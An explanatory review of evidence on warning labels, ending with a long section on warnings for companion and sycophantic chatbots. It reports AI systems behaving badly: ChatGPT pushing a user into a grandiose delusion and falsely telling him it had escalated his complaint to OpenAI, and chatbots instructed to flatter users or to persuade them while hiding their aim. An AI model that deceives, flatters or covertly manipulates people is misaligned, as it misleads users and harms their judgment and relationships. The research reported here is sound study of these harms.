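Social media warnings are the newest, and their content is the most similar to a warning about companion chatbots. The best experiment so far measured people's opinions of the messages but not their social media use. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* (2026) reports that researchers showed 15 messages, laid out as if on an Instagram page, to 1,012 people aged 13 to 29. Thirteen were health warnings, one suggested a break from the screen, and one was a control message about seatbelts. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media.

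Every health warning did better than the seatbelt message, but the break message is a more informative comparison. According to HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens, young adults* (2026), most health warnings scored higher than the break message by an average of 0.16 to 0.30. The addiction warning differed by only 0.07, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

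In the Stanford experiment, warnings about addiction discouraged people least. That is a bad sign for the dependency banner in New York's A9317, because addiction was the tested danger closest to dependency. Warnings about mental health in general, depression and anxiety discouraged people most. Anna Grummon, who led the study, speculated that people can picture these harms happening to themselves or their friends. Perhaps "addiction" sounds like an exaggeration to someone who just likes the app.

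California's warning was written to withstand a lawsuit and concedes that social media may benefit some young users. It still scored about as well as the other health warnings, despite being longer. A cautious, legally defensible message may therefore lose less force than feared, at least by people's own estimates. But participants were predicting their reaction to a message they had just read, and their predictions, like the San Diego smokers' thoughts about quitting, don't show that behaviour changed. The researchers say the next step is to test whether the warnings reduce use. They also note that social media laws mostly require pop-ups, which people may experience very differently from a label that stays on a pack.

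### Would a companion warning share the features that seem to help?

The more successful warnings tended to provide new information, be hard to ignore, suggest a clear alternative action or involve a change that was easy to make. None of these trials isolated all four features, so how much each contributes is partly guesswork.

New information may help warnings change behaviour, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the effect for either cigarettes or alcohol. The picture warnings increased attempts to quit smoking without changing beliefs about risk. In Canada, knowledge about cancer rose almost as much in Yellowknife as in Whitehorse, yet alcohol sales didn't fall in the Northwest Territories, where Yellowknife is located.

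A warning about dependence would tell many chatbot users something new. The survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that few Americans think chatbots affect their relationships. But the warning would be harder to make believable than one about alcohol and breast cancer, because that link is settled science, while the evidence on companion chatbots is mixed and the risk probably varies widely between users.

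The benefit users feel makes this worse. Smokers enjoy cigarettes but don't take the enjoyment as evidence about lung cancer. With a companion chatbot, the benefit and the alleged harm both concern mood and loneliness, so someone who feels less lonely after an evening's conversation has what looks like proof that the warning is wrong, even if the habit is slowly crowding out other people.

Vivid warnings have better support. In San Diego, adding pictures to packs made people like their cigarettes less, while removing the branding had no clear effect on how much they liked them. But it isn't obvious what photograph would show emotional dependence. A picture of a lonely person at a screen would imply that the chatbot caused the loneliness, which researchers haven't established. A court would probably also view it less favourably than the text warnings that companies are already challenging.

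The pictures on packs also started conversations, which Brewer and colleagues think may have reinforced the effect. Partners and colleagues can see a pack left on a table, but people mostly talk to companion chatbots in private, so a warning there would rarely prompt a friend to ask about it.

Chatbot warnings could most easily improve on the current proposals by giving users a clear alternative action. During the Yukon labelling, alcohol sales fell most when the labels told people how much was too much and how to count it. The practical advice may have helped, but the order of the labels makes it impossible to be sure. Brewer and colleagues removed a quitline number from their cigarette labels because companies had contested it in court, and they expected that including it would have made the effect larger.

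Researchers have not established a safe level of use for companion chatbots, so warnings cannot yet give a limit like "no more than 10 drinks a week". Hours may also be the wrong thing to count if the harm depends on what people use a chatbot for. A warning could still suggest something specific, such as ending the conversation for tonight or ringing a particular friend, which is useful even if the size of the risk is unknown.

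The difficulty of complying with a warning is harder to fix. A shopper in Whitehorse could comply by buying one fewer bottle, but a smoker who wants to quit faces withdrawal, and far more people in the four-week trial tried to stop than managed a week without smoking. Closing a companion app is easy for a light user but could feel like a bereavement to someone who considers the companion their closest friend. Making compliance easy isn't enough by itself, either. In the gambling experiments, participants could comply by keeping money they already had, and the slogan still didn't help.

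### Why a small effect could still matter

Even the good results here are small. If the estimate from the four-week trial is right, 19 more smokers in every 1,000 had gone a week without smoking when given picture warnings instead of text. An individual smoker can expect little from a label, but an effect of this size might matter to a health department with millions of smokers.

Brewer and colleagues cite an American advertising campaign in which former smokers described their illnesses. It raised the share of smokers who tried to quit by only 3.7 percentage points, but across the country that came to an estimated 1.64 million attempts and 220,000 people who quit. Three months of advertisements cost $54 million, while a label costs much less to maintain.

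Platformer estimated that 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. If a warning led 1.9% of them to make a helpful change, about 23,000 people would benefit. The 1.9% comes from cigarettes and is used only as an illustration, since nobody has shown that a chatbot warning would achieve it.

A small average effect can also mean a much larger proportional fall in the number of very heavy users. Suppose that weekly hours with a companion chatbot follow a bell curve, and that harm is concentrated among the 2.3% or so of users who are more than two standard deviations above the average. If a warning reduced everyone's use by a tenth of a standard deviation, an effect size of 0.1, the share of users above the original threshold would fall to about 1.8%, a drop of more than a fifth.

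That result depends on heavy users cutting back as much as everyone else. If only casual users respond, average use falls but the number of people in danger stays the same. Small harms also add up, so a slogan that slightly increased betting would be a serious problem across a whole country.

Detecting small effects also requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 3.8% to 5.7%, a trial needs nearly 2,000 people in each group, almost twice as many as Brewer and colleagues had. An experiment with a few hundred chatbot users could therefore miss an effect large enough to justify the warning. Companies with millions of users could run a much larger experiment and measure time spent from their own records instead of relying on users' memories.

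## Do people stop noticing a warning they see often?

People pay less attention to a warning when they see it repeatedly, and the decline can start with the second viewing. In a three-week experiment with phone apps, the share of risky apps that people rejected after a warning fell from 87% to 55%. Regular users of a companion chatbot could see the same notice hundreds of times a year, so it could lose much of any effect it had at first. But not all warnings lose their effect this way. Most people who see a full-page browser warning about a dangerous website still turn back.

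### How habituation works

Habituation is a simple form of learning. The first time a message appears, the brain forms a mental model of it. When the message returns, the brain compares it with the model and responds less if the two match. Users don't choose to do this, and it usually saves effort, since most things that recur without consequence don't deserve attention.

People's mental model of a message fades when they stop seeing it, so their attention partly recovers. If the message's appearance changes, it no longer matches the model and attracts attention again. But a new message that closely resembles an old one may match well enough that people tune it out the first time they see it, which psychologists call generalisation.

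People also dismiss warnings for reasons other than habituation. A tired user responds less to everything, including things they have never seen. Some users read a warning, weigh it and decide not to follow it. Others have learned from experience that the danger never arrives.

The remedy depends on why people ignore the warning. A new colour may catch the eye of a user who has stopped noticing it, but it won't persuade someone who read it last week and disagreed. Dismissal rates alone can't separate these cases. For example, doctors override most of the drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. An override may be sound judgement rather than the "alert fatigue" that critics often blame, because many alerts concern drug combinations that the patient has taken safely for years.

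### What brain scans and eye movements show

Researchers can observe habituation directly by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) that activity in the brain's visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning and fell further with later viewings.

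Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked the decline in attention over five days. Each of the 15 participants lay in a brain scanner at the same time every day and rated the severity of 40 security warnings. Each warning appeared four times a day, for three seconds each time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between viewings, sometimes with a symbol or a red background and sometimes with a jiggling or zooming animation.

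On the first day, participants' eyes stopped an average of 9.1 times on each image. By the fifth day, the average had fallen 19% to 7.35. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that varied. Participants recovered some attention overnight, but less than they had lost. The scans showed clear recovery on the second, third and fourth days and none on the fifth.

In ordinary life, nobody sees 160 warnings in half an hour. People may also look less at a familiar warning and still heed it, as a driver can obey a stop sign after a glance.

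### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

To measure behaviour, Vance, Jenkins and their team built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Before each download, a notice listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They tested the students on these rules, and told them that the store was independent and that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

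At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, and the 47 whose warning kept changing rejected 76%.

The fall came from many small losses. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra warning of the unchanging kind multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973:

odds after *n* warnings = starting odds × 0.973ⁿ

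The average student saw about 71 warnings, and 0.973 to the power of 71 is about 0.14. Multiplying by 0.14 lowers the odds from roughly 8 to 1 to a little over 1 to 1, close to the observed 55%. A loss of under 3% per warning would be very hard to detect in a one-day study.

Students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when they hadn't seen a warning for at least a day, but the data are compatible with anything from no increase to a nearly fivefold one.

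Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. That can't easily explain the gap between the groups, since neither suffered consequences, but it may explain part of the fall in both. Users of companion chatbots are in a similar position, because each conversation ends without visible harm.

### Routine notices can weaken a new warning

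People may ignore a warning on a companion chatbot the first time they see it because they are already used to dismissing other notifications. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day. The researchers then tested whether dismissing routine notices makes people careless about a security warning they have never seen before.

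In one experiment, 600 people recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notice showed their score, and they had to click a button to continue. At some point, a security warning that seemed to come from the website appeared instead. Some people saw it after their first picture, before any score notices, and others saw it after 14 notices.

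The table shows the approximate share who clicked through each warning, calculated from the published odds. About 60 people saw each warning at each point.

| Warning | No score notices first | After 14 score notices |
|---|---|---|
| Location permission (looked most like the score notice) | 25% | 46% |
| Browser add-on (looked fairly similar) | 25% | 39% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros (looked different) | 13% | 8% |
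| Saving a program (looked different) | 3% | 3% |

The location result is fairly strong evidence of generalisation. The add-on result is in the same direction, but the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 4.24, which includes 1, or no effect. The researchers found no clear change for the two warnings that looked different.

To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. If fatigue were making people rush, they should have rushed past the duck too, but people who saw it after 14 notices responded no faster than those who saw it at the start. Practice remains a possible explanation, because participants were also learning where to click.

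A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), found the same carry-over in three further experiments, two of them in the field. Making the warning look different from ordinary notifications reduced the effect, as did making people respond to it differently.

### Why many people still heed browser warnings

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from web browsing. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what Firefox and Chrome users did at more than 25 million security warnings. In most cases, they turned back when warned about malicious software or phishing, where a fake site tries to steal passwords. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of the malicious software warnings and 9.1% of the phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%.

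These warnings filled the whole page, named a specific danger, and were almost always right. Users more often clicked through warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, doing so 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Many of those were false alarms caused by badly configured but harmless websites. Google's later redesign of Chrome's version raised the share of people who heeded it from 37% to 62%.

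Even so, the browser records contain signs of habituation. Chrome users clicked through warnings about the most common kind of identity error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the less common expired certificates. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But the records don't follow individuals over time, and the common error may appear more often on sites that people have good reason to trust.

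*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) asked more than 6,000 people why they had heeded or ignored a warning they had just seen. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. But the survey probably undercounts habituation, because people can't easily report that they weren't paying attention.

A companion warning would lack several advantages of a malware warning. Many of the people who saw it would be in no danger, and any danger would be gradual and uncertain. To heed it, people would also have to leave something they came for, whereas someone who turns back from a suspicious website can usually find the same information elsewhere.

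### A permanent banner

A banner that stays on the screen without interrupting the user is probably the easiest kind of warning to ignore. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 participants looked at the browser's padlock icon or other signs of a secure connection while browsing normally.

In one experiment, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails that linked to phishing sites. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw a warning that didn't interrupt them, compared with 45% of those who saw an interrupting warning in Internet Explorer and none of those who saw one in Firefox. The groups were small and the software is obsolete, but differences that large are hard to dismiss.

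A banner above every companion conversation would soon look like part of the app.

### A notice every three hours

Almost no one would see a notice that appears only after three hours of continuous use. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without stopping. People probably spend longer with companion chatbots than with general assistants, but three-hour sessions are likely to be unusual there too.

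The table applies New York's rule to three patterns of use, assuming that a long break restarts the clock. The last column uses a rough benchmark of 71 notices, the average number of warnings in the app-store experiment.

| Daily use | Opening notices a year | Three-hour notices a year | Days to reach 71 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 365 | 0 | 71 |
| Two sessions of 2¾ hours | 365 | 0 | 71 |
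| 7 hours without a break | 365 | 730 | 24 |

Someone who chats for five and a half hours a day in two sessions sees no more notices than someone who chats for 15 minutes. The seven-hour user gets notices in the middle of a conversation, but also reaches 71 notices three times as fast. If habituation depends mainly on the number of viewings, the people who use the companion most will stop paying attention to the notices soonest. A three-hour gap between notices might slow habituation, but the experiments measured recovery only after a day or more.

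Changing the notice's appearance would probably help. The app-store researchers varied the design but kept the type of information the same, so a law could set a notice's wording and still require companies to rotate its design. Many countries already make tobacco companies rotate the pictures on cigarette packs. The two pack trials described earlier lasted four weeks and three months, too short to show how quickly a picture becomes less effective over years. Even the changing app warning lost 11 percentage points in three weeks, so variation slows habituation but doesn't stop it.

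### A notice triggered by what the user says

Oduro's proposed notice would appear only during emotionally heavy exchanges, so most people would have little chance to get used to it. The main difficulty is false alarms.

OpenAI estimates that about 15 in every 10,000 users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every 10,000 users, it would send a notice to about 14 who show the signs and about 100 who don't. Only one notice in eight would reach the right person, and people who received the others would learn that the notices are mistaken. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people it was meant to catch.

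Even an accurate detector could trigger warnings too often in the worst cases. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the chatbot had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. If each flag had produced the same notice, Brooks might have become used to it within days. An escalating response would make more sense, starting with a notice, then changing how the chatbot replies, and then putting the user in contact with a human.

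The notice should also look different from the chatbot's own messages. When Brooks asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Users who have been misled like this have little reason to trust a safety message that looks like another reply.

### Pop-ups, pauses and time limits

Interrupting people gets their attention, but interruptions can become routine too. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people respond repeatedly to the same pop-up, then changed some of its text. With an ordinary pop-up, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. More people responded when the design kept them from dismissing the pop-up immediately, but some of these designs also became less effective with repetition. The two that stayed effective made people interact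 with the text that mattered.

Requiring extra clicks seems to do little on its own to stop people from bypassing a warning. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as many times as needed.

ChatGPT's break reminder is fairly easy to dismiss. According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, OpenAI's sample pop-up had the words "Just checking in", a question about whether this was a good time for a break, and a "Keep chatting" button. The score notice in the Batman experiment was similar, in that people also dismissed it with one click to get back to what they were doing.

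OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". A reminder that feels natural is less annoying, but the research on generalisation suggests it is also easier to overlook. A design more like those that resisted habituation might ask users to enter how much longer they plan to chat, then show them their answer when the time is up. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a companion chatbot.

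Companies are still adding reminders. Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* that OpenAI was including them in its expanded protections for teenagers. In *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, Bonifacic (2026) recommended the reminders in Anthropic's chatbot Claude. But neither OpenAI nor Character.AI appears to have published figures on how many users stop when a reminder appears, how soon they return, or whether the twentieth reminder works as well as the first. The companies could answer all three questions by showing the reminder to a random half of the users who reach a given session length.

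Some evidence suggests that a real break from AI is good for people. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, reported an experiment in which regular users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks felt less lonely and interacted with more people in person. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reported that the experiment had 625 participants and that loneliness remained lower after the break. Most participants used AI mainly for everyday tasks, so people attached to a companion chatbot might react differently. Two weeks without AI is also a far longer break than the few minutes a pop-up might prompt.

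A time limit that ends the session avoids the problem of habituation because it works whether or not the user reads anything. The April version of California's SB 1119 set such limits for children. But if an adult can override a limit with one tap, it becomes another pop-up to dismiss, and a determined user of any age can open a different chatbot.

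## Do warnings change how people respond to a chatbot?

When researchers warned people that a chatbot might try to persuade them, the chatbot changed their political opinions only about half as much as it did without the warning. When other researchers warned people that a chatbot flatters its users, those people trusted it slightly less but stayed about as sure that they were in the right. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference to either outcome.

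The result about flattery is more relevant to AI companions, which usually take their user's side. But each of these experiments used only one short conversation. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of warnings with people who already used an AI companion.

### A warning about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, such as a time they had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified. All participants used this sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed.

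One group saw no banner. Another saw an AI disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human", which resembles the notices New York and California require. A third saw a sycophancy warning, which identified the chatbot as AI and added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last saw an impact warning, which was the sycophancy warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

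The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both risk warnings made people think slightly worse of the chatbot. Trust in its integrity fell by *d* = 0.18 with the sycophancy warning and 0.16 with the impact warning, and trust in its competence fell by 0.11 with each. Participants also rated the chatbot as less objective, and their inclination to use it again fell by 0.15 and 0.11 respectively.

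The researchers then asked participants how right they thought they had been, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on the answers.

A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore decided in advance to accept that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval was below *d* = 0.15. In the table, which follows this rule, positive numbers mean that the banner weakened the influence of the flattery.

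| Outcome | Banner | Benefit (*d*) | 95% interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sure of being right | AI disclosure | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the line |
| Less sure of being right | Sycophancy warning | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Less sure of being right | Impact warning | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| More willing to repair | AI disclosure | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
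| More willing to repair | Sycophancy warning | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| More willing to repair | Impact warning | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet the rule, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Both risk warnings may have made people slightly less sure that they were right, but the data show that any benefit was small. The impact warning had the most alarming wording and produced the clearest null result, which was on willingness to repair the relationship.

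For companion chatbots, the fall in people's intention to return may matter more than the other results. If the danger is dependence, a warning that makes people come back less often could help them even if they still believe everything the chatbot tells them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the fall as reduced dependence. But they measured intention with a single question, minutes after a chat with a research chatbot, and the studies of cigarettes and alcohol show that such intentions often fail to change behaviour.

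### A warning about persuasion

Three months later, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reported a much more encouraging result from two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic and then talked with a model instructed to shift it. The model argued against each participant's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

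Before the conversation, some participants read a warning of just under 60 words. It explained that models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.89. Besides stated opinions, the measure included a choice of which of two charities should get $100.

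In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics with xAI's Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, although the interval just includes zero. The reduction was almost the same, at 3.50 points, for participants who were also told which side the model would argue.

When Orchinik and Rand combined the results, the warnings had cut opinion change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The raw reduction was 2.06 points out of 100. These figures seem inconsistent, because opinions in the unwarned groups moved by an average of 8.42 points, and 2.06 is about a quarter of that.

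This can happen when two averages weight topics differently. In an invented example, a warning halves the shift on two topics, from 4 points to 2 on housing and from 12 to 6 on immigration. If housing gets nine-tenths of the weight because more people discussed it, the average reduction is 2.4 points. If the average shift without a warning counts both topics equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, even though the warning halved the shift on each topic.

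The warning therefore removed about half of a fairly modest effect. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Some of the 8.42 points probably came from this tendency, which a warning can't prevent, so the warning may have stopped more than half of the actual persuasion.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. That is almost the reverse of the flattery experiment, in which trust fell and influence barely changed. The flattery experiment measured trust in a particular chatbot rather than in AI generally. Even so, changes in trust seem to be a poor guide to whether a warning has protected anyone.

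### Why telling people "this is AI" does so little

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI disclosure with a warning about persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw an AI disclosure on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. A third saw the same disclosure, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue and the order to hide its aim.

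Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI disclosure and 6.3 when people could read the instructions. In a test the researchers had planned in advance, the AI disclosure was practically equivalent to no notice. A difference between the two of more than 3.7 points (*d* = 0.15) was very unlikely.

Of the participants who saw the disclosure, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no notice wrongly remembered one. This supports the explanation suggested by Oduro's interviews, that users of emotional-support chatbots already know they are talking to an AI.

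*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that labels naming an AI or a human author had no significant effect on how far written messages about policy shifted opinions. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average, and nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI can lower their opinion of it without reducing how much they follow it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 801 people replies about an imagined conflict and told them the writer was either a person or an AI, without changing the wording. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but its flattery influenced them as much as flattery from the supposed human.

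This gap helps explain why older studies disagree. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which people rated an AI author as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Disclosures will tend to look more powerful in experiments that collect ratings than in experiments that measure what people go on to believe or do.

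*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found a similar gap with a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' physiological signals. After the researchers revealed this, users rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. Because the disclosure always came halfway through the session, boredom or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

### Why did one kind of warning work better?

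The flattery study is unlikely to have missed an effect on belief in being right as large as the one in the political experiments. Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, using the same kind of eight-turn chat, implies that sycophancy makes people surer they are right by about *d* = 0.63. A warning that halved this effect would have a benefit of roughly 0.32, but the intervals for the two risk warnings reach only 0.19 and 0.20.

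The comparison is less clear for willingness to repair. Sycophancy reduced it by about 0.26, and half of that is 0.13. The interval for the sycophancy warning includes 0.13, but the interval for the impact warning doesn't.

Timing and length may have mattered. Orchinik and Rand's participants read a paragraph before they started, while Ibrahim and colleagues put risk warnings of only two or three short sentences above the chat, where they were easy to ignore. But participants evidently noticed these banners, because they trusted the chatbot less. A better position also can't make a message effective if it gives no new information, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI disclosure failed with both a card and a banner. It might help a more informative warning, which researchers could easily test by asking people to read the sycophancy warning before the chat.

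The topic is another possible explanation. Someone may have no firm opinion on rent control but care a lot about whether they treated a friend badly. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a related distinction between misinformation, which concerns claims about the outside world, and sycophancy, which concerns the user's view of themselves.

The most useful test of that idea is whether warnings work when a chatbot flatters people in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on such conversations, with 3,285 people. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. If that result holds up, the topic alone can't explain the difference, because warnings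 failed in politics too when the chatbot agreed with people.

A more plausible explanation is that people find it easier to resist a chatbot that disagrees with them than one that agrees. In most of the political conversations, the chatbot was trying to change the participant's mind, so heeding the warning meant keeping an opinion they already liked. With a flattering chatbot, heeding it means giving up a comfortable conclusion and admitting fault.

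*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports this resistance in its transcripts. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view on economics that most economists reject, and had ChatGPT argue for the economists' position. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more. Messages that named an opposing party reduced persuasion more than one that mentioned bias in general.

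The chatbot in this experiment argued for the expert view, so resisting it meant holding on to a misconception. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message. The warning made people harder to persuade but no better at judging whether the chatbot was right.

The idea of an opponent doesn't explain everything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had their chatbot argue for an assigned policy whether or not the participant already supported it, and found no evidence that reading the instructions worked less well for supporters. Perhaps a hidden purpose alerts people even when they like the conclusion. The sycophancy banner described a behaviour without giving a motive. A banner might work better if it explained that the company earns more when users keep chatting, but none of these studies tested one.

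Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings that warnings don't change. None of their banners clearly changed how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. They also cite earlier research in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. This is discouraging for warnings on companion chatbots, which people use largely to feel understood.

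A stronger message might still work. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. The banners reduced perceived objectivity by only *d* = 0.11, which may have been too little to make a difference.

Knowing that a chatbot flatters might not protect even a perfectly logical user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that they could still become confident in false beliefs after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The trade news site PPC Land reported that warning the simulated users did not solve the problem. One difficulty is that someone who knows a chatbot often flatters still can't tell which replies are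 flattery. The simulation shows that this can happen under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

### Warnings about mistakes

The most familiar chatbot warning is about accuracy. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and telling them to check important information.

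Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students gave the chatbot's advice about half the weight that people usually give advice in similar experiments. A warning can't do much to change the behaviour of people who are already sceptical, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who trust a chatbot too much.

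*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on false chatbot answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions studied. The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most studies measured only reliance, so it is often unclear at which of these steps a warning failed.

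The review describes an experiment in which 400 people used a chatbot's advice on logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But these measures generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. In another study, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, much as the sycophancy warning lowered trust in the chatbot. But it didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

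More specific help seems to work better. In a study of three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. Links to sources can also reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. But explanations on their own can make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

A study of medical chatbots adds weak evidence. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. However, an AI tool wrote the disclaimers and their wording varied, and the researchers did not separate the effects of the disclaimers from those of accuracy and tone.

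A warning on a companion chatbot could also be specific. It could explain that the chatbot has only the user's side of an argument and suggest asking what the other person would say, which would give the user more to check than a general statement that the chatbot may validate users. Dependence is harder to check because no source can tell users whether a particular conversation is harmless or part of a growing problem.

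### What happens when the chatbot itself changes

In the sycophancy experiment cited above, Cheng and colleagues assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

The table compares these effects with those of the sycophancy warning. The second column gives approximate effect sizes, calculated from the published differences and intervals.

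| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy (*d*) | Effect of the sycophancy warning (*d*) | Share the warning offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +0.63 | −0.08 | About an eighth |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | About a quarter |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | About two-thirds |
| Trust in its competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | About a third |
| Intention to return | +0.31 | −0.15 | About half |

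The warning offset much more of sycophancy's effect on how people saw the chatbot than of its effect on how they saw themselves. The warning's first two effects are also small enough to be due to chance.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of changing the chatbot's design. It combines two separate samples, and the non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. The researchers had no neutral version. A company that only toned down its chatbot's praise would probably see a smaller effect.

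The difference between the chatbots also affected the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that people apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after non-sycophantic replies, but in only 50% after sycophantic ones. In a further experiment, whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like did not significantly affect people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

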